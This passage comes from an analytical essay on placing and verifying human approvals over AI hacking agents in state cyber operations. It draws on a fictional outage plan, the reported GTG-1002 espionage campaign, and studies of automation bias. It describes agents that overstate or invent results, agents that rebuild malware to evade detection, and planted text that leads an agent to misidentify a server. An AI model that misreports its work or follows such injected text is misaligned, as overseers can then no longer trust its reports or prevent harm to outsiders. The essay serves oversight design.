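For each step that changes a system, planners should work out whether halting means finishing the step, reversing it or freezing it partway. They can often divide a long change into short ones, with a safe stopping point after each. If they cannot, and an interruption would hurt outsiders, a person should approve the change before it starts, because nobody can safely stop it once it is under way.

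The exception is easy to abuse because an agent or an ambitious officer can nearly always argue that a little more work would leave things tidier. An agent that receives a halt order should complete only the steps that people listed beforehand for that situation, finish them within a fixed time, and ask about anything else. In the British procedure, too, the service does not grant itself the extra time.

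### What a power to stop requires

An operator can stop an agent only if the order reaches it. A defender might notice any message, so designers of covert tools keep messages rare, and an agent on an isolated network may be unable to receive any. Suppose an agent makes contact once an hour and disables a payroll firm's machine just after a contact. The operator learns of it an hour later and needs half an hour to understand the report and get a decision. The order then waits another half hour for the next contact. By the time it arrives, the firm has lost two hours, although everybody responded promptly.

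The operator also has to know which machines the agent has changed, what those machines do, which effects are under way and what would happen if the agent stopped now. A tool that sends as little data as possible, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do, leaves out most of this information. If the agent alters a system's logs to deceive the defender, its own operators cannot rely on those logs to check its reports. They may have to watch from outside, for example by checking whether the payroll firm's public services still respond.

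A halt must reach every copy of the agent. A copy on a laptop that is switched off when the order goes out will miss it and resume work when the laptop is turned on again. The service needs an accurate count of copies, and no copy should be able to make another without adding to the count. Help Net Security reports that self-deletion is part of the ECHOTRIBBLE design, but this does not solve the problem. A deleted copy cannot reverse the changes it made, and operators cannot distinguish it from a copy that has lost contact.

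Finally, people need time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. A service can create this time by making the agent wait ten minutes before any step it cannot reverse. Working out whose agent is responsible also takes time. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. Secrecy could lengthen this delay for a state. When a company reports a strange outage, the state's own staff may also struggle to recognise tools that outsiders cannot trace.

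If an attack will be hard for operators to monitor, the people who plan and approve it have to examine it more closely beforehand. If nobody can contact a tool, the commander should assume that it will do everything it is capable of, and approve it only if that would be acceptable.

### Deadlines and automatic shutdown

A deadline built into the software, such as Stuxnet's expiry date, stops every copy whose clock is right, without any contact from operators. A stricter version ends the agent's permission unless someone keeps renewing it, perhaps every hour, so the agent stops if an operator falls asleep or the connection fails. Renewal requires regular messages, however, so it is poorly suited to covert tools. Designers can also make an agent shut down if it detects that it is outside the approved network or if one of its safety checks stops working.

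These devices limit how long a mistake can last, but they don't detect one. A deadline is set beforehand, based on a guess about how long the operation will be worth the harm. It won't end the operation early if a payroll system fails in the third hour or the foreign government complies in the tenth. Automatic triggers respond sooner, but only to problems that somebody foresaw. Shutting down the agent without regard to what it is doing can also leave a system half altered.

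Shutting down the agent may not end its effects. In the fictional plan, the agent restores the server after a two-day outage. If the agent crashes in the thirtieth hour, or the foreign unit finds and deletes it, the outage has no end date. The service should choose a method that needs the agent to keep the server down, so that losing the agent ends the outage. If no such method exists, the service needs a way to restore the server without the agent, and the operator should test it before the commander approves the outage.

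## Placing approvals when an AI agent does the work

In the fictional case, people have to confirm which machine is the command server, accept the route through other firms' equipment, approve the outage, and respond whenever the agent stops because it is unsure. One team could do this for one careful operation. But an agent can act every second for days, and a service may want to run dozens of operations at once, so the service has to decide how much of the agent's work a single approval should cover.

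### Models made for a single engagement

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the person is there to prevent accidents, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to give feedback that helps train the model. The usual military definitions, set out in The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, depend on whether a system may select a target and apply force without a person's authorisation.

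"On the loop" has a narrower background. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons let people supervise weapons without approving each shot when the weapons were defending a base or a crewed vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks. The operator of such a weapon watches one place for one kind of threat and knows what a correct response looks like.

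A hacking agent takes thousands of actions, each dependent on earlier ones, and most mean little alone. Reading a list of connections, logging in and opening a folder are routine, yet in sequence they can take the agent from the hosting company's equipment into the payroll processor's records. An operator who saw only the request to open the folder would have no reason to refuse it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action by a long-running agent "impossible by construction". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees and recommends that people decide at defined points based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. "Impossible" is a little too strong, since a service can always make the agent wait, but waiting slows the work and a reviewer learns very little from one action out of context.

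### What one approval covers

An approval can cover a single action, a phase of the operation, a class of actions, or the whole operation.

The commander's approval of the outage covers a single action, and the commander knows which machine will go down, when, and for how long. This is the most informative kind of approval, but it is practical only for the few actions that matter by themselves.

A service can control a phase with an approval gate, a fixed point at which the agent must wait for a person's decision. The agent collects evidence during one phase, such as mapping, and the reviewer considers it all together before the next begins. But agents don't work in neat phases. An agent may still be mapping one part of a network when it is already inside another, and in AISI's Zero Energy test the models skipped a stage the designers had expected them to go through. Planners should attach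 a gate to an event that software can detect, such as the first login to a machine with a new owner, because the mapping phase may have no clear end.

An approval for a class of actions lets the agent do any number of similar things, such as reading the settings of every machine on a list. Pre-set bounds consist mostly of such approvals. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that routine work go ahead without review while it stays inside a "declared envelope". That works if something other than the agent can tell whether an action belongs to the class. Software can check an address against a list, but it can't reliably check whether an action is "necessary" or "harmless". A class also needs a limit on quantity, because restarting two hundred civilian machines causes an outage even if restarting one is only a nuisance.

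In the US programme that lets companies act against foreign criminal groups, the two directors approve each operation as a whole, in a "cyber operations package". Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits must stop and notify the government. It must also report at once if it comes to believe the operation may have effects too severe for the directors to approve.

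How much control this gives depends on how detailed the packages are, which the memorandum leaves to later procedures. In mid-October the administration was still finding people to lead the programme (DiMolfetta 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*). The company also has to stop only once it discovers the problem, and if an agent does the work, the company will discover only what its monitoring records. The memorandum's examples of exceeding the limits all concern Americans or systems in American hands, so if the directors want an agent to stop at a foreign clinic, they will probably have to write that into the package.

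The four units can be combined. In the fictional case, the minister approves the operation, the commander approves classes of action within it, and the agent still waits at a gate before the outage.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes approval before an action, review after it, and triggers that halt the agent when software detects a sign of risk, such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence. Review after the action suits only actions that operators can undo. Low confidence is the weakest of these triggers, because an agent may be highly confident even when it is wrong about whose machine it has entered.

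Services that adopt existing hacking agents may find that they seldom require human approval. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and found that offensive agents act more autonomously than defensive ones, which often need human approval. One likely reason is that researchers try offensive agents on test networks, where a mistake does little harm, while defenders work on live systems. A service that uses such an agent in a real operation has to add the approval steps itself.

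### The gates in the GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented example of people placing approval gates around a hacking agent is a 2025 espionage campaign, and nearly everything known about it comes from Anthropic. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

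People chose the targets. A software framework then divided each intrusion into tasks, gave them to several instances of the agent, and tracked progress over several days. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. At its peak the agent carried out several operations a second.

After choosing a target, the operators still approved three decisions: the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the scope of the data to take and keep. In Anthropic's example of an exploitation, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed its findings for two to ten minutes. In its example of a database theft, the agent worked for two to six hours and the person reviewed for five to twenty minutes. The reviews took between about 1% and 17% as long as the work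 they covered.

All three approval gates came later than their names suggest. The agent had already written an exploit and tested it against the target before anyone approved the exploitation. According to Anthropic's summary, people authorised the use of stolen credentials, but in its detailed account the agent tried them on one system after another, and people decided only about particularly sensitive systems. In the database example, the agent had copied the account records and given itself a way back in before a person approved the final selection of data. A state that copied this arrangement would be approving intrusions that had largely happened. If the agent in the fictional case could read payroll records before the gate, the employees would have lost their privacy whatever the commander decided.

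The operators had their own reasons to check the agent's work. Anthropic found that the agent often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, claiming credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The approval gates let people catch such errors before wasting effort. A lawful service could put gates in similar places, but its reviewers would also have to consider harm to the people affected by the operation, which takes longer than checking that a password works.

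The figures deserve some caution. Anthropic inferred the division of labour from the speed, volume and pattern of requests to its own model, and could not see what the operators did elsewhere. They may have spent hours checking results with other tools, in which case the reported review times are too low. Anthropic also sells the model, so it had an interest in showing that the model was capable and that its use was well policed. No outside investigator has published comparable measurements, and Just Security treats the account as a claim. The general pattern, in which people approve a few steps and an agent does the work between them, is easier to believe than any exact percentage.

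This way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations by states, criminals and lone individuals that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while agents did most of the rest. In one case, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, agents rebuilt the group's malware on their own whenever a security product detected it. The operator mainly stepped in to revise the agents' written instructions, and so was deciding on rules more than on actions. A service that works this way should require approval for each change to the instructions, since one edited line may affect every later operation.

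### How many reviewers an agent needs

Suppose the fictional agent takes one action a second and one action in a hundred needs approval. That makes 36 approvals an hour. If each review takes five minutes, every hour of the agent's work needs 180 minutes of review, the full time of three reviewers. Three would still fall behind, since requests arrive unevenly and nobody would have time to clear a backlog. To fill three posts day and night, the service would need about thirteen people on forty-hour weeks, before holidays and illness.

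This assumes that the agent does other work while it waits for approval. If it stops at every request, it works for 100 seconds and then waits for 300, so it completes 900 actions an hour instead of 3,600. One reviewer is then enough, though that reviewer is busy for 45 minutes of every hour. A service can therefore either assign more reviewers or accept a slower agent.

Tighter bounds can also reduce the number of approval requests. If only one action in a thousand needs approval, reviewers spend 18 minutes on each hour of the agent's work. A service could reach the same 18 minutes by cutting each review to thirty seconds, but a reviewer can't find out in that time who depends on a machine. A manager looking only at the totals might not notice the difference.

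Approval gates at a few fixed points take much less of a commander's time. With four gates of ten minutes each, one operation needs 40 minutes of approval time, and thirty parallel operations need 20 hours. One commander could manage that in half a working week if the requests came evenly. If all thirty reached a gate on the same afternoon, the last agent would wait nearly five hours. Some operations will fail early, as most did in the GTG-1002 campaign. If only five of the thirty got past the first gate, the total would fall to seven and a half hours.

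These sums cover only time. Reviewers also make mistakes, and *Agent-Native Applications* warns that their work gets worse when requests come too often or are too rushed.

Supervision on the loop needs fewer people, but the agent keeps working while they react. Suppose the operator takes three minutes to notice a problem, understand it and stop the agent. At one action a second, the agent completes 180 more actions in that time, about two of which would be the kind that needed approval in the earlier example. At four actions a second, it completes 720. If the same fault appears in thirty operations at once, agents working at the slower rate complete 5,400 actions in those three minutes.

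What the agent can do in those three minutes matters more than how many actions it takes. If it reads 180 settings it is allowed to read anyway, the delay is harmless. But if it can enter a new machine every ten seconds, it will have entered eighteen machines. A limit of one new machine every five minutes would reduce that to one at most. The service can slow only the steps that matter and let the agent do everything else at full speed.

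The operator also has to recognise a problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that monitoring needs a signal that separates a bad action from an unusual one. Staff may know what is normal on the Army's own network, but almost everything is unusual in a foreign data centre that the service has never entered, so alarms based on novelty would go off constantly.

The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article from May 2026, argues that waiting for people is a serious disadvantage against adversaries who let machines decide. It cites an industry tracker in which the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed exploit fell below one day in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026), the FBI said that attackers using one AI tool had sometimes gone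 from choosing an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

As with automatic counterattacks, the need for speed is a better reason to skip human approval when a state is defending its own networks than when it starts an operation at a time it chooses. In the fictional case, forty minutes spent at the approval gates will rarely decide whether the outage succeeds. The same article also recommends that if a service's reviewers cannot verify a decision, the service should either slow or narrow the system, or admit that the decision is autonomous and hold the people who designed and authorised it responsible. That seems right whether or not one accepts the argument about speed.

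### US Army Cyber Command in 2026

US Army Cyber Command has publicly described how it decides what its agents may do alone. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten soldiers and civilians that builds agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. By August, 17 units of agents were searching the Army's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. Eubank, who leads the command, said at the time that his staff ask each day whether a person or an agent should be responsible for a given risk, and that people were still responsible for all of it.

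The command gives each agent a human job description and trains it to the same standard as a human. Staff watch it do routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether it may continue a task without human intervention, as Riley Ceder reported for Military Times. The board thus approves classes of action, one task at a time. This makes an identifiable group responsible for each extension of autonomy, which is better than letting operators gradually come to trust the agent. The Army has not published what evidence the board requires, whether its permissions expire, or whether it has considered any tasks on foreign networks.

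MeriTalk reported that Eubank said all of this work has a human in the loop, but he added that every team of agents checks in with its human team daily, which makes the first statement harder to interpret. A daily check does not by itself put a person in the loop, because an agent that acts once a second takes 86,400 actions between checks. Both statements would be true if the agents only make recommendations, or if they also wait for approval before doing anything consequential. The public accounts don't establish which. People often use these terms loosely, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says they routinely conflate the different kinds of supervised and autonomous system. An outsider can test such a statement by asking which actions the agent cannot take until somebody approves them.

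Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. He gave no details, so the comparison may overstate the agent's speed. If it is even roughly right, a reviewer who needed only a tenth of the officer's time would still spend more than two weeks checking two days of output. In practice, people would have to check a sample or test the results in some other way, and the command has not explained which it does.

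DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) also reports the plan to loosen the agents' limits step by step, which the *Singapore Consensus* recommends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, suggests recording reviewers' decisions and considering automatic approval for any type of action they always approve. A cyber service should be wary of doing this, because constant approval can also mean that reviewers have stopped reading the requests.

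Even an accurate record of 300 consecutive successes is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1%. If an agent took 36 such actions an hour, that rate would mean a failure about every three hours. The calculation also assumes that future conditions resemble past ones, so the board should grant autonomy for a task in a particular setting and reconsider it whenever the command changes the model or the setting.

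Other parts of the American military describe different arrangements. Wanda Jones-Heath, the principal cyber adviser to the Department of the Air Force, said in October that "the human must always make a decision", according to MeriTalk's *DAF Cyber Adviser*. The Army's Project Griffin will use agents that respond to intruders on the Army's own network within limits that human operators set. For the offensive ECHOTRIBBLE programme, the Army wants an agent that needs minimal oversight. It would therefore accept less supervision on other people's systems than on its own, even though it knows less there about who might be harmed.

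### Choosing a model at each decision point

Where a law or an order names the person who must decide, the planner has no choice to make. For every other decision point, the planner can work through these steps in order:

1. Work out what would remain if the action proved wrong and operators then undid all they could. If the lasting harm is more than trivial, a person must decide beforehand.
2. Work out who outside the target might suffer. If they face more than a passing inconvenience, a person must decide beforehand, even if operators could reverse the effect.
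3. For every decision that a person must make, check what the reviewer will be able to see. If the only evidence is the agent's own summary, get independent evidence. If there is none, restrict the agent so that the decision doesn't arise.
4. Check whether the agent can wait. If it can, put a gate immediately before the action. If it can't, a person should approve that action in advance, for named systems and with conditions that cancel the approval.
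5. For the remaining actions, compare the time a person needs to intervene with the time the agent needs to do harm. If the person is quicker, put that person on the loop. If not, use pre-set bounds, with limits on speed and quantity, and review the records afterwards.
6. Add up the reviewing time for all the operations that will run at once. If it exceeds what the staff can give, run fewer operations or slow the agents, and leave the length of the reviews alone.

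The third step, giving the approver what they need to judge a request, is the easiest to skip. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can "independently see into the loop". They describe records so long and scattered that even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, may be impossible to answer in practice. Showing the approver more data won't help much. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that a request for approval show the action, the reason for it, what it will change and how to undo it. A cyber service should also show whose system it is and where that information came from, because the agent's stated reason may be wrong.

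The guide also advises presenting related requests together. Grouping helps when the combined effect matters, as with a route through several firms. But it can hide one dangerous request among many harmless ones, so a batch should contain only similar requests, and the reviewer must be able to reject any of them separately.

In the fictional case, the procedure gives these results:

| Decision point | What decides it | Model |
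|---|---|---|
| Mapping the network | Little lasting harm, and the agent may not open files | Pre-set bounds, with a limit on how fast it probes |
| Confirming the command server | A mistake would hit a stranger, and the agent can wait | Gate, with evidence from outside the agent |
| Moving along the route | Other firms own some machines, and the agent enters each in seconds | Gate for a list of named machines, then bounds with a speed limit |
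| Changing shared network equipment | The freight and payroll firms could lose their connections | Gate, before the change begins |
| Taking the server offline | Contested trade-off with harm to outsiders | Gate, immediately before the outage |
| Restoring the server at the forty-eighth hour | Waiting for a person would prolong the harm | Pre-set bounds, with an operator checking that it worked |

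The original plan put an operator on the loop while the agent moved towards the server. This fails the fifth step because the operator sees only an address and needs three minutes to stop an action that takes seconds. Instead, the commander approves a list of machines drawn up during the week of mapping, and the speed limit gives the operator a chance to catch an error in the list.

The plan now has four gates, which take the commander about forty minutes in a week if each review takes ten. The last row has no gate because, if the agent had to wait for permission to restore the server and nobody answered, the outage would continue beyond the two days the minister approved.

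## Checking that a person really decided

The revised plan for the fictional case makes the agent wait for the commander at four gates. But the commander could approve every request unread, and the file would look much the same as if they had thought hard about each one. Anyone who supervises the operation or investigates it later needs a way to tell whether the commander considered each request before approving it.

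### Five conditions

An approval is a decision only if the approver has authority, information, understanding, time and a real option to refuse. Each condition leaves evidence that an outsider can check.

Authority is the easiest to check. The inspector looks for an order or delegation that predates the request and covers the particular action. In the fictional case, for example, the commander has authority to approve the outage but not the erasure of the server.

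To check what information the approver had, the inspector needs a stored copy of what the approver saw when deciding. A file assembled after an incident will contain facts the approver never saw. The copy should include at least one piece of evidence that did not come from the agent.

A person can have all the evidence and still not understand what follows from it. Dotterrer and colleagues say that operators of network-defence agents must be able to understand why an agent acted and judge whether to intervene. The best sign that an approver understands is a reason in their own words that mentions something specific to the case, such as a payroll run due on Friday, rather than a phrase like "necessary and proportionate" that would fit any request.

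To judge whether the approver spent enough time on a request, the inspector compares the interval between opening and approving it with the amount of material to review and the number of other requests the approver handled that hour.

An approver can really refuse if the agent waits until somebody answers and the approver isn't penalized for refusing. Earlier refusals that the service respected are good evidence of both. An approver who has never refused may have had no reason to, so their record doesn't show whether they could have.

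An approval counts as a decision only if it meets every condition. For example, someone who was given only the agent's summary hasn't really decided, even after an hour of reading.

### How well people review what a machine recommends

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on it in a security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, that they believed came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

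When an algorithm made the suggestion, participants with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching. The chance peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much, but the differences are modest and switching was often the right choice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following the algorithm when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public. (The paper also gives 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they include rounds in which the advice was right.) Training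 may explain the gap, but the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did.

Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of those rounds. Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it. A commander who dismisses an agent's correct warning about a clinic does the same kind of harm as one who accepts a wrong identification.

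Reviewing a week of an agent's work is very different from judging an aircraft in ten seconds. Coding agents are a closer comparison, because their users also approve work that software has done in many steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users approve without really deciding, since most of the requests are harmless.

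The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one of the agent's requests with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A software filter blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring their approval added almost nothing to the filter's protection.

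Anthropic published these results to justify replacing users' approvals with the filter, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Even so, the drop within a session fits "approval fatigue", Mitchell and colleagues' term for when users stop paying attention to what they approve.

People can also check carefully and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. In some tasks the fault passed the automatic checks, and participants had to find it themselves. They fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence that the work met the requirements at four or five out of five.

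Few of the failures were due to laziness, since participants did some checking beyond the compulsory step in 65 of the 71 cases. But in 23 cases this checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants produced evidence that could expose the fault in only 35 cases, and they misread it in five of those. A commander who asks the agent whether it is sure about the command server is making a generic check, whereas asking whether the food contractor's server would produce the same traffic could expose the mistake.

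The study also helps an inspector choose what to measure. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they dealt with the fault and 5.8 on the others, though the repair itself must have taken some of the extra time. Successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing, so a log of clicks and keystrokes is a poor measure of attention. Participants with more programming skill did better, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. The groups were small, but this suggests that commanders in a cyber service need to learn about networks more than about the agent's controls.

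None of these experiments tested officers approving real intrusions. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on overseeing AI is mostly controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Real stakes might make a commander more careful than a paid tester, but secrecy and a long shift might make the commander less careful.

### Review times in Gaza

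The best-known allegation of empty approvals concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported that an AI system called Lavender had recommended people as bombing targets and that Israeli officers had approved them after reviews of about 20 seconds. The reporters relied on anonymous intelligence officers, one of whom described using the time mainly to check that the target was a man.

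The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues consider the account of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect". Drawing on a later Washington Post article, they attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

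Neither side has published the records that would settle the matter. A rule requiring an independent examination doesn't prove that analysts did one, and a few officers' accounts don't establish how common the short reviews were. A final step of 20 seconds might be enough to confirm a file that another analyst spent a day on. In that case, an inspector should ask to see that analyst's work. If nobody did such work, 20 seconds is too short to establish much about a person.

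The explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer would not show that an officer decided about each target. A commander who accepts a confidence level has decided how many mistakes to tolerate across all the targets, but somebody still has to judge whether each person targeted is one of those mistakes.

### When the agent writes the summary

Participants in the aircraft experiments could look at the aircraft, but a commander reviewing an agent's work usually sees only the agent's account of what it found. That account can include invented results, as the GTG-1002 operators learned.

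*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first, one participant asked the agent to order a pizza and believed its log, which listed three items added to the cart when the cart held only two. In another task, the agent had to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent could not find a child's price and estimated one, which happened six times and was noticed by only three participants.

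The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide, but the participants' explanations support it, as those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the steps looked reasonable.

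If the agent mistook the food contractor's server for the command server, its steps would look reasonable too. A more useful summary would list what the agent assumed and what it looked for but didn't find, such as any sign that the machine carries orders to troops.

In the third study, a new display based on these lessons helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Participants who missed an error were more confident than before. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that describing an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability".

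An adversary may also have shaped the summary. A language model takes in its instructions and the material it finds as one stream of text, and Dotterrer and colleagues point out that it has no principled way to separate commands from content. A defender could leave text on a clinic's server that leads the agent to report that the server belongs to the military unit. The commander would then be reading the defender's claim in the agent's words, and asking the agent to confirm the claim would not help.

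### Remedies and their limits

Planners should already be getting evidence from sources other than the agent, but the order in which the analyst sees the evidence and the agent's report also matters. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The analyst should therefore write down which machine the other evidence points to before opening the agent's report.

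Two sources may have the same origin. For example, another agency's entry may have come from an earlier scan by the same agent. An inspector therefore has to trace each source back before counting it as independent.

A service can also plant requests with a known right answer and count how many the reviewer catches. For example, a request might present the food contractor's server as the command server, with a clue in the attached intelligence. As in Anthropic's test, approving a planted request must not trigger anything. These tests directly measure whether a reviewer catches errors, but they take many trials. A reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still, at 95% confidence, be missing about a quarter of such errors. With that many trials, a commander who makes four decisions a week would see more planted requests than real ones, so the tests suit exercises better than live operations.

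Planted errors may also improve attention, though perhaps only briefly. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the finding is tentative, but it is a reason to spread tests out instead of running them all in an annual course.

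Asking people to approve fewer, more important decisions probably helps. Anthropic reports that users who approve nearly every individual request reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading it. But a plan describes only what the agent expects to do, so the commander still needs approval points during the operation.

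A low refusal rate can warn that a reviewer is approving requests without checking them, but refusal rates are misleading as a target. If one request in a hundred contains a serious error, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Another reviewer could refuse 3% at random and look stricter while catching almost nothing. If managers reward refusals, reviewers will refuse requests for trivial reasons. Managers learn more by also counting questions, changes and requests for further evidence, and comparing these counts with how well each reviewer catches planted errors. A reviewer who has approved 400 requests without asking a question is worth checking on.

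The commander's conflicting roles are harder to correct. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the user of an agent has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time. The commander wants the outage to succeed, but is also supposed to notice reasons to call it off. A second officer with no stake in the mission can do some of the checking, as long as the commander can't overrule them without leaving a record. But requiring both officers to sign gives no protection if each assumes the other has read the file.

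### An overseer's checklist

An overseer can work through these questions for any approval:

1. Did the approver have written authority for this action before the request arrived?
2. What did the approver have in front of them, and which parts came from a source other than the agent?
3. Does the stated reason mention a fact specific to this operation, including who outside the target might suffer?
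4. How long did the approver spend, and how many other requests did they handle in the same hour?
5. What would the agent have done if the approver had refused or had not answered?
6. When did the approver last refuse, question or change a request, and did the service act on it?
7. How many planted errors has the approver caught, and out of how many?
8. Do records from outside the agent confirm that it did what the person approved and nothing more?

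A bad answer to the first, second or fifth question is normally enough to conclude that nobody with the authority and the means to decide did so. Bad answers to the third, fourth, sixth and seventh are grounds for an interview, where the overseer should ask the approver to explain the choice without looking at the file. Asking how confident the approver felt doesn't help much, since the programmers who missed faults felt confident too. The eighth question tests whether the agent obeyed, which the approver may have had no way to control.

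Here are two invented records of the approval for the outage in the fictional case, with the answers in the order of the questions.

| Question | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The commander, under the minister's approval | A duty officer, whose delegation covers only mapping |
| Evidence | The agent's summary, an intercepted order and another agency's file on the server | The agent's summary, 46 pages long |
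| Reason | "Start moved to Friday night so that payroll can finish. Freight firm has a second line." | "Target verified. Effects proportionate." The same words appear in 31 earlier approvals. |
| Time | 55 minutes, including a question to the analyst; one other request that hour | 18 seconds; 26 requests that hour |
| No answer | The agent waits | The outage starts after five minutes |
| Earlier refusals | Rejected one proposed route that week | None in 412 requests |
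| Planted errors | Caught seven of eight in exercises | No tests |
| Afterwards | Network records match the approval | Nobody compared them |

The second record might pass a hasty inspection more easily because every box is filled in and nobody has expressed a doubt. The first contains a question, a delay and a change of plan. The new start time is its best evidence of a real decision, since someone who had not understood the risk to Friday's wages would have had no reason to move the outage. The overseer should still check that the change was the commander's idea and not the agent's suggestion.

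The checklist tests only whether a person decided, so a decision that passes can still be wrong. The commander in the first record may have been wrong, for example if the intercepted order was a deception. Even if the duty officer in the second record approved the right server by luck and the outage did no harm, the overseer should record it as an outage that nobody decided on.

In the second case, the inquiry should first question whoever sent the duty officer 26 requests an hour and set the agent to go ahead after five minutes without a reply. The officer should answer for approving something outside their authority, but closing the case by disciplining the officer alone would blame them for other people's choices.
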